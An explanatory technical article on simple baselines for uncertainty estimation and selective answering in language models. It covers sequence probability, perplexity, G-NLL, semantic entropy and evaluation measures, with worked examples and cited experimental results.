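# Simple baselines for uncertainty estimation and selective answering in language models

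## What an uncertainty score is and what selective answering means

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a language model's answers a score that tracks how likely the answer is to be wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write false answers as fluently as true ones, so an answer's wording is a poor guide to its reliability. A usable score lets whoever runs the model withhold doubtful answers, either by declining to reply or by passing the question to a person or a stronger model. Researchers call this selective answering or selective prediction, and the idea is decades older than language models.

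Some methods use a probability that the model already computes. Others train extra networks or run several versions of the model. The methods that need the least computation serve as baselines, which a more elaborate method has to outperform to justify its extra computation.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it takes the question and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The token probability is the value it gives to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these values along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

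P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose a model names Australia's capital in two tokens, "Can" and "berra", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. The answer then has probability 0.72.

A decoding method picks a token at each step. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so in principle a repeated question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the sampling temperature T sets how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 flattens them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

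Many uncertainty scores compare several answers to the same question, so temperature affects them. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) point out in *Generating with Confidence* that such scores degenerate at temperature 0, because every answer is identical and there is no variation to measure.

### What a score needs from the model

Computing the probability of an answer requires access to the model's token probabilities. Comparing sampled answers, or asking the model how sure it is, requires only the text it generates. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a software library of uncertainty scores, calls the first kind of score white-box and the second kind black-box. A few scores, such as semantic entropy, have both versions. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, and can weight each group by token probabilities or by the number of answers in it.

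The division hardly matters to anyone running a model with downloadable weights, because they can see everything. Customers of commercial models often have less access. Developers who requested token probabilities from models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series got an error saying that these "are not supported with reasoning models", according to a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, though GPT-5.1 did return some. Customers also have less control over temperature than before. A user in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, found that GPT-5 nano accepted only the default value of 1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its customers that the temperature setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Users can still sample several answers under these restrictions, but they can't request greedy decoding.

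### Uncertainty, confidence and ignorance

Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from lack of confidence, though people use the two terms as synonyms. An uncertainty score U(x) depends only on the question x and describes how spread out the model's possible answers are. A confidence score C(x, s) also depends on one particular answer s. Say a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, with "Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice. The question has a single uncertainty score, whichever answer the user sees. If confidence is the share of samples that agree, it is 0.8 for "Canberra" and 0.2 for "Sydney". When Lin and colleagues tried to predict whether individual answers were right, confidence scores generally did better than uncertainty scores. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, instead treat a confidence score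 as an uncertainty score with the order reversed. This is good enough for a system that has already settled on one answer per question, where the negative of the confidence score can be used as an uncertainty score.

A second distinction concerns where the uncertainty comes from. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more training data or a better model could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where more data cannot improve on a prediction of 50%. With language models, this uncertainty comes more often from ambiguous questions than from randomness. Lin and colleagues (2023) asked when the Philadelphia Eagles had won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 were defensible, since the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model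 that has learned all this may still alternate between the two years, which can look like a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that wording alone can have the same effect, because a model that has learned the answer can still phrase it in several correct ways.

Abstaining only on the epistemic part would require measuring the two kinds separately, and *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this can be done cleanly. In its simplest example, a learner has two hypotheses left: an event always happens, or it never does. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree would call it maximal here, while those who count the remaining hypotheses would call it close to zero. Estimates of the two kinds also tend to rise and fall together, with rank correlations from 0.8 to 0.999 in experiments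 the paper cites across many methods. In conversation, the boundary also shifts, because a system can make irreducible uncertainty reducible by asking a question such as "do you mean the season or the calendar year?"

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention and say that entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, cannot separate them on its own. The simple scores therefore mostly measure total uncertainty. This causes limited problems on test questions. Lin and colleagues argue that if the questions are about equally open-ended, ranking them by total uncertainty should still roughly rank them by ignorance, and *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that the makers of its question sets had removed most of the ambiguity.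 Real users don't filter their questions this way, so a deployed system will withhold some good answers.

### The rule for abstaining

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule for selective answering, in which the model answers if the uncertainty score s(x) is at or below a fixed threshold τ and abstains otherwise.

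The rule comes from work on pattern recognition. It is usually traced to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers with a "reject option", although *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis to Chow's earlier paper of 1957. In Chow's model, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a smaller penalty c. The best policy is to abstain whenever the probability of being wrong exceeds c. With c = 0.2, a two-class classifier should answer only when one class has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier does not have to estimate this probability exactly, only whether it is above the threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

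Assigning a loss to an abstention is often difficult. One alternative is to cap the error rate and answer as many questions as the cap allows. Another is to fix the share of questions to answer and make as few errors as possible among them. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations have the same kind of solution, which is to answer when an input's expected loss is below a threshold. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as their expected loss is enough to build this rule. When inputs fall exactly on the threshold, the optimal policy may have to choose at random which of them to answer. This rarely happens with a continuous score, but a score that counts agreement among ten samples takes only a few distinct values, so ties are common and some error rates can't be achieved without this random choice.

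So a score need not be a probability to be useful. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), similarly says that an accurate ranking of the examples is often sufficient. Choosing τ is a separate problem that requires labelled questions.

### Measuring how well a score works

Most measures of a score's quality assess how well it ranks answers, because the ranking is what matters. Suppose a model answers six questions, and a score orders the answers from least to most uncertain as right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

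AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The example has three wrong answers and three right ones, which make nine pairs. The score orders every pair correctly except one, in which the wrong answer in third place has a lower uncertainty score than the right answer in fourth. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

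Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those. If the system never answers, the selective risk is undefined, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. Raising the threshold step by step lets in one more answer at a time:

| Answers let through | Latest one | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/6 | 0 |
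| 2 | right | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| 6 | wrong | 1 | 1/2 |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve doesn't always rise as coverage increases. In this example, the error rate is lower when the system answers four questions than when it answers three.

The accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information by plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers against the fraction rejected. The area under it is the average of those accuracies, about 0.75 in the example. Hendrickx and colleagues call this area AURC, where higher is better, but *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses AURC for the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

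AUROC does not depend on how many of the answers are right. The accuracy-rejection area does, heavily, and a bare value means little without two reference points. A random score earns the model's plain accuracy, 0.5 in the example. An oracle that rejects every wrong answer before any right one would earn about 0.81, and no score can do better with these six answers. The prediction rejection ratio, the measure that *LM-Polygraph* adopts, places a score between these two points:

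prediction rejection ratio = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

For the six answers, the ratio is about 0.82. A score no better than chance gets 0, and a negative value means rejecting answers by this score tends to remove the better ones first. The ratio also works when answers have graded quality, as translations do, whereas AUROC needs each answer marked right or wrong.

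Rescaling makes a large difference to Lin and colleagues' 2023 results. Semantic entropy had an accuracy-rejection area of 79% for LLaMA on one question set and 18% for OPT, an older model, on a harder set. LLaMA answered 61% of its questions correctly and had a ceiling of 87%, while OPT answered fewer than 9% correctly and had a ceiling of 23%. The formula rescales the two areas to 0.70 and 0.67, so semantic entropy worked about equally well in both cases, and nearly all of the gap between the original figures came from the models and the questions.

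Research on uncertainty scores often uses those two question sets. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short factual answers. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google's search engine, paired with reference answers. Lin and colleagues used 9,960 questions from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, and had the models answer without consulting any documents. The same LLaMA model that got 61% on TriviaQA got 24% on Natural Questions.

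### What makes a baseline simple

A simple baseline needs no training, has few settings to tune, takes little compute, and uses only the text or the token probabilities. *LM-Polygraph* sorts its methods by compute, memory and need for training data, which makes it easy to see which ones don't qualify. Density-based methods, which measure how far a question lies from the model's training data, are quick to run but need access to that data. Ensembles need several versions of the model.

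Sampling-based methods are a borderline case of a simple baseline. They meet the other criteria, but *LM-Polygraph* rates their compute requirements as high because the model has to answer the same question repeatedly. The amount of compute depends on the number of samples, and Lin and colleagues got useful scores from as few as three. The probability of a single answer takes the least compute, with almost none added, because the model already computes the token probabilities as it writes the answer. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a similar score, the probability of the top class, is the standard baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs in ordinary classification.

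## Scoring one answer by its token probabilities

The cheapest uncertainty scores use the token probabilities of a single answer. Software adds the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying them, since the product of hundreds of numbers below one can become too small for a computer to store. The summed negative log-probability of an answer with T tokens is

sum = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token T)]

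The sum is zero if every token has a probability of 1, and it grows as the answer becomes less probable. For the "Canberra" answer, which has a probability of 0.72, the sum is 0.33. *LM-Polygraph* lists this score as maximum sequence probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) introduced the name G-NLL for the sum over a greedily decoded answer.

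Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average, and perplexity is the exponential of the average:

average = sum / T

perplexity = exp(average)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 corresponds, on average, to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step. The average and the perplexity always rank answers in the same order, so a system can use either.

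A third option is to score an answer by its least probable token. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this minimum as its confidence score, because one wrong digit makes a numerical answer wrong and several high-probability tokens can mask a low-probability one. Suppose one answer has seven tokens at 0.9, and another has six at 0.99 and one at 0.5. Their total probabilities are about 0.48 and 0.47, and both have a perplexity of about 1.11, but the minimum is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

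All of these scores need only the probability of each token the model wrote. A related score, mean token entropy, averages how spread out the model's probabilities were at each step, so it also needs the probabilities of tokens the model did not write.

### Whether to divide by length

Dividing by length can reverse the order of two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 | nine tokens at 0.95 |
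| Probability of the whole answer | 0.684 | 0.630 |
| Sum | 0.380 | 0.462 |
| Perplexity | 1.135 | 1.053 |
| Least probable token | 0.8 | 0.95 |

B is the less certain answer by the sum, but A is less certain by perplexity or the minimum. The sum and perplexity always rank two answers in the same order if the answers have the same number of tokens.

The reason to divide by length is that every extra token adds to the sum, even if the model is nearly sure of it. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, mathematical word problems and news summaries, and found that the sum rose with the length of the output. There was little reason for this in translation, since a translation's length depends mostly on the length of the original, and quality hardly varied with length.

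But perplexity had a length bias too, in the opposite direction, falling as outputs got longer. Aichberger and colleagues suggest this is because most tokens in an answer are easy to predict, so averaging dilutes the few improbable ones, which are the most informative about a possible error. In their question-answering experiments, the plain sum did better than its length-normalised version in all 18 settings. The gap was small for short answers. For the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the AUROC was 0.824 against 0.811 on short answers and 0.649 against 0.532 on full-sentence answers.

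The best choice therefore depends on the task, and the 2023 experiments in *LM-Polygraph* support this. With Vicuna 7B, an early open chatbot, perplexity did better on German-to-English translation, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.41 against 0.32 for the sum. The sum did better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, with 0.35 against 0.11 for perplexity. A short factual answer may depend on one doubtful name or number, while the possible errors in a translation are spread over the whole sentence.

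Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction for when neither version is satisfactory. It fits a straight line to the scores of many outputs as a function of their length, and then subtracts the line's prediction from each score:

corrected score = score − (α × length + β)

If the line predicts 1.1 for a 20-token translation and the actual score is 1.5, the corrected score is 0.4. Fitting the line takes no labels. In mathematics, though, longer solutions were wrong more often, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. For such tasks the method uses labelled outputs to fit a second line, of quality against length, and then adds back the part of the trend that reflects quality. Any test of these corrections also depends on the correctness label. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a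 bias shared by the score and the label distorts AUROC rankings.

### Why a single answer might be enough

Sequence probability began as a convenient baseline with little theory behind it. Aichberger and colleagues derive it from proper scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the true probabilities.

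To turn a scoring rule into an uncertainty score, draw an answer from the model and grade the model's own distribution against it. The expected penalty shows how unpredictable the model's output is. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −log p(y) for the drawn answer y, and its expected value is the entropy over all possible answers:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Predictive entropy estimates this quantity directly, and semantic entropy applies the same formula to meanings instead of exact wordings.

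Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the drawn answer is the model's most probable answer, y\*, and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then

1 − p(y\*)

This expression depends only on the probability of the most probable answer, y\*. Replacing the expression with −log p(y\*), the sum of the negative log-probabilities of that answer's tokens, leaves the ranking of questions unchanged.

The two rules differ in how they treat the less likely answers. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on two questions. On one, the remaining probability is split between two answers, at 0.3 and 0.1, and on the other it is split among forty answers, at 0.01 each. The entropies are 0.90 and 2.15, but the zero-one uncertainty is 0.4 for both. The zero-one rule arguably suits selective answering better, since Chow's rule for abstaining also depends only on the chance that the chosen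 answer is wrong.

However, the derivation covers only the model's distribution, not whether that distribution matches the facts. The full formula has a second term for epistemic uncertainty, which requires averaging over all the models that the training data would support. Aichberger and colleagues leave it out, as most work in this area does, because it is hard to estimate for a model with billions of parameters. They also acknowledge that a model trained on consistent falsehoods can be wrong with low uncertainty.

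Finding the most probable answer exactly is impossible in practice because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding approximates it by picking the most probable token at each step, but can miss the most probable answer overall. For example, suppose the most probable first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, for a total of 0.30. Greedy decoding would choose this answer over one whose first token has a probability of 0.4 and continuation 0.9, for a total of 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial answers at each step. On TriviaQA, it improved the score only slightly over greedy decoding, while scoring a randomly sampled answer was clearly worse than scoring the greedy one.

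### Why entropy is harder to estimate

Entropy is usually estimated by sampling N answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Improbable answers make this average unstable because each adds a large amount, but only when it is sampled. In the example with forty unlikely answers, a sample contributes 0.51 if it is the top answer and 4.61 if it is any other. With ten samples, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.63 around the true value of 2.15. Greedy decoding, by contrast, gives the exact probability of its answer.

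Aichberger and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples that suffices for each quantity. With plain sampling, an estimate of the maximum log-probability is within ε of the truth, except with probability δ, if

N ≥ (1 / P) × log(1/δ)

where P is the total probability of all answers whose log-probability is within ε of the best. For entropy, the corresponding condition is

N ≥ (b − a)² / (2ε²) × log(2/δ)

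where a and b are the lowest and highest log-probabilities that any answer can have. Take ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. If the near-best answers hold half of the probability, six samples are enough for the maximum. If log-probabilities span a range of 10, the entropy bound asks for 738. Both conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so the real gap may be much smaller.

A simulation with known answers supports the same conclusion. The researchers generated 2,000 artificial distributions over four-token sequences with a vocabulary of 20, so each had only 160,000 possible sequences and could be enumerated. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum sequence probability, while the entropy estimates varied substantially even when they used multiple samples. A noisy estimate may still rank real answers well, so the comparison also needs a test on real questions.

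### The G-NLL experiment

Aichberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each in a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version. Pre-trained models only continue text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems. The models answered each question once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence.

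G-NLL used only the greedy answer. The scores it was compared with, all based on entropy, used ten answers sampled at whichever of three temperatures worked best on separate questions. The researchers marked short answers both by word overlap with the reference and with a judge model, and marked full-sentence answers only with the judge. This gave three settings for each model, or 18 in total. They averaged each result over the three question sets.

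G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721. Discrete semantic entropy, the best rival, had 0.707, and plain predictive entropy had 0.677. G-NLL came first in 13 of the 18 settings, with a statistically significant lead in five of them. It lost in these five:

| Model | Answer | Marked by | G-NLL | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | short | word overlap | 0.792 | 0.799 |
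| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | short | judge | 0.699 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | sentence | judge | 0.562 | 0.600 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, pre-trained | sentence | judge | 0.612 | 0.624 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, instruction-tuned | sentence | judge | 0.615 | 0.629 |

Four of these gaps are about one standard error or less. The clearest loss is for full-sentence answers from the largest instruction-tuned model, which is the closest of the six to the chatbots people use. The published results show a similar pattern when averaged by type of model. G-NLL led discrete semantic entropy by 0.730 to 0.708 on pre-trained models, but only by 0.711 to 0.707 on instruction-tuned ones. For chatbots, then, G-NLL's main advantage was that it took less computation, because it scores one answer that the system had to generate anyway, while discrete semantic entropy needs ten more answers and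 a model to compare their meanings.

No score did well on full sentences. On sentence-length answers to Natural Questions, G-NLL's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59 for every model, barely above chance.

More recent models show how much the result depends on the model. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 16 scores on models that answered without reasoning first. Their AUROC values on TriviaQA were:

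| Model | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.676 | 0.710 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.814 |

Over all tasks and measures, sequence probability ranked highest among the scores that need only one answer. But it was well ahead of semantic entropy on the larger Qwen model and far behind on both Llama models. A team choosing a score for a new model should therefore compare the candidates on its own labelled questions rather than rely on the average from someone else's experiment.

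### Paraphrases, filler and missing probabilities

A correct answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It's Canberra" with 0.3 and "The capital is Canberra" with 0.15. The probability that it names Canberra is 0.95, but the greedy answer's probability is only 0.5. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that G-NLL ignores meaning. They define a version that uses the probability of the most likely meaning, but estimating it takes several samples, which removes the saving in computation.

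Filler words also distort the score. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", most tokens restate the question, but the model's uncertainty about how to begin the sentence counts as much as its uncertainty about the city. This helps explain the poor results on full sentences. Asking for a short phrase avoids much of the problem, as does scoring only the tokens that state the fact, if software can find them reliably.

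Both problems arise with computer programs, since programmers can solve the same task in many ways. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, Ou and colleagues found that sequence probability had AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.48 with the two Qwen models and 0.59 with the smaller Llama. The standard errors are about 0.05, so these values are hard to tell apart from chance.

The token probabilities may also be unavailable. In 2024, Aichberger and colleagues wrote that commercial interfaces typically provided them, but users of OpenAI's GPT-5 series have since had requests for them refused. An interface that provides them can still restrict how the model generates its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) obtained token probabilities from GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Qwen and DeepSeek, but they had to sample from DeepSeek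 at a temperature of 0.7 because greedy decoding returned no probabilities.

The study used questions with four numbered options, so the probability of a single token, the option number, could serve as the model's confidence. With this format, paraphrases and filler words don't affect the score. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did.

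### When the model reasons first

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before their final answer, so the answer's token probabilities measure P(answer | question, reasoning). Once the reasoning has reached "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly answer 42, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The useful quantity is P(answer | question), which averages over all the chains of reasoning the model might have written.

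Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains lead to 42 and 40% lead to 36, and the model assigns its final answer a probability of 0.99 after each chain. The token score is 0.99 for either answer, although the model's overall probability of answering 42 is only about 0.6. Sampling several chains and counting their final answers would reveal the disagreement.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect in text-only models. Seven models, including GPT-4o, each answered more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven models, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

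The researchers also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, reasoning increased this error in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Poor calibration alone wouldn't harm a system that only needs to rank its answers.

But the ranking can suffer too. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL 8B answering directly, the same model with a prompt to reason, and a version whose training had taught it to reason. The prediction rejection ratio of sequence probability was:

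| Question set | Direct answer | Prompt to reason | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (animal breeds) | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level problems) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 64% with direct answers to 80% with the reasoning model, but the token-probability score lost nearly all its value for deciding which answers to withhold. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the majority became more useful for that decision, improving from 0.345 to 0.767. On animal breeds, however, it became less useful, falling from 0.525 to 0.223.

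To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Most of the drop in the ratio on these questions therefore came from the model having already stated the answer in its reasoning.

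The size of the effect varies between models. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured the entropy of the answer tokens, again on questions about images. Entropy detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.899 for the standard Qwen3-VL 8B, but only 0.492, no better than chance, for the reasoning version. For GLM-4.1V 9B, another reasoning model, the AUROC was still 0.716.

Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer brings back the problems of length and filler on a larger scale. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) points out that the probability of a whole response tends to fall as the response gets longer, and that many of its tokens serve only grammar or coherence.

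Scoring an answer by the least confident stretch of its reasoning doesn't remove the length bias. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested DeepConf, which averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average as the score. A small reasoning model wrote 16 solutions to each of 500 math problems. When ranking solutions to the same problem, the score had an AUROC of 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on school problems. Preferring the shorter solution gave 0.715 and 0.636. A longer solution has more chances to include a low stretch, so its minimum tends to be lower even if the reasoning is no worse. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, the AUROC was 0.486 and 0.520, which is about chance.

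## Sampling several answers and counting their meanings

Sampling avoids the problem of paraphrases by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning. If the model reasons first, the software compares only the final answers.

### The procedure

1. Ask for a short answer. Two long answers can agree on some claims and differ on others, and it is then unclear whether they mean the same thing.
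2. Sample K answers, usually five to ten. Each request starts afresh, so that the model does not see its earlier answers.
3. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" does not entail the exact date, so these two stay apart.
4. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups, which are called meaning clusters.

The usual method for the third step is bidirectional entailment clustering. The first answer starts a cluster. For each later answer, an entailment model checks whether it and the first member of each existing cluster entail each other. The answer joins a cluster if they do, and starts a new one if it matches none.

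### Three scores from the same clusters

Suppose a model names Australia's capital ten times. Four samples read "Canberra", two "It's Canberra", three "Sydney" and one "Melbourne". As answers to this question, the two phrasings with "Canberra" entail each other, so the samples form three clusters of 6, 3 and 1. They give three scores:

- The number of clusters is 3.
- The share of the largest cluster is 6/10, or 0.6. This is a confidence score, and subtracting it from 1 turns it into an uncertainty score of 0.4.
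- The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.898 nats, a nat being the unit of entropy under natural logarithms.

With ten samples, the entropy ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to ln 10 = 2.303, when all of them differ. The three scores can rank questions differently:

| Cluster sizes | Number of clusters | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
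| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.639 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.898 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.228 |

An even split between two answers is the most uncertain case when measured by the largest cluster's share of the samples, but the second least uncertain when measured by the number of clusters. The number of clusters doesn't reflect their sizes, and the largest share doesn't reflect how the remaining samples are divided. Entropy depends on the size of every cluster. The largest share is the sample-based counterpart of the zero-one rule behind G-NLL, applied to meanings instead of exact wordings.

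A weighted version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities where they are available. It adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers in each cluster and divides by the total for all the distinct answers sampled:

share of a cluster = (sum of the probabilities of its answers) / (sum over all sampled answers)

Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.35, "It's Canberra" 0.15, "Sydney" 0.20 and "Melbourne" 0.05. The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with a total of 0.50, and the other two clusters have totals of 0.20 and 0.05. Dividing each total by their sum of 0.75 gives shares of 0.667, 0.267 and 0.067, which have an entropy of 0.803.

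### How the method developed

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They tested it on pre-trained OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. They sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning with DeBERTa-large, a small entailment model. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded a threshold.

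On TriviaQA, the largest model gave answers with an average of 1.89 distinct meanings for questions it answered correctly and 3.89 for those it got wrong. The number of distinct meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy and 0.80 for length-normalised entropy over exact wordings. On CoQA, where the model could read the relevant passage and its samples mostly agreed, the number of meanings did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.77 for semantic entropy.

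The 2023 formula for semantic entropy averaged −ln p over the clusters, wrongly giving each the same weight regardless of size. For clusters of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 1.339 instead of 0.898, because the single "Melbourne" answer counts as much as the six naming Canberra. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, called this estimator improper and got better results by weighting each cluster by its probability. The method's inventors made the same change. A blog post from OATML, their research group at Oxford, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, adds that bugs in the code had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been. The 2023 figures therefore probably understate how well the method works.

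In the better-known test, published in *Nature* as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats every time, which sampling cannot detect.

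The researchers tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google queries and arithmetic. The models answered in full sentences and without any supporting passages. GPT-3.5 judged entailment, and GPT-4 marked the answers right or wrong. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC values were:

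| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The lead of 0.10 over ordinary entropy shows how much grouping by meaning can help when answers are full sentences. The comparison did not include the probability of the greedy answer, so it does not show that sampling is better than scoring one answer. In the G-NLL experiment, which did include it, semantic entropy came second. Its lead over ordinary entropy was also much smaller there, perhaps because most of the settings used short phrases, which can be paraphrased in fewer ways.

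Discrete semantic entropy did about as well as the weighted version in the *Nature* experiments, likely because the two versions usually give the clusters similar shares. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested five instruction-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the shares were almost identical on average. The weighted version did have an advantage when a very rare meaning turned up among the samples, because the discrete version gives one such answer out of ten a share of 0.1 however improbable it was. Such cases are uncommon enough that the discrete version is a reasonable default.

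### Checking the claims in a longer text

The procedure doesn't work on a whole paragraph. If a model writes someone's biography twice, one version may describe the person's family and the other their career, so the two differ in meaning even if the model knows all the facts. Farquhar and colleagues' solution was to turn each claim into questions:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the text.
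2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software groups the three answers together with the original claim and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

Suppose a biography gives someone's year of birth as 1962, and the model answers the question "In what year was she born?" with 1962, 1962 and 1958. Counting the year in the biography, three of the four years agree, so the entropy for this question is 0.562, out of a maximum of 1.386.

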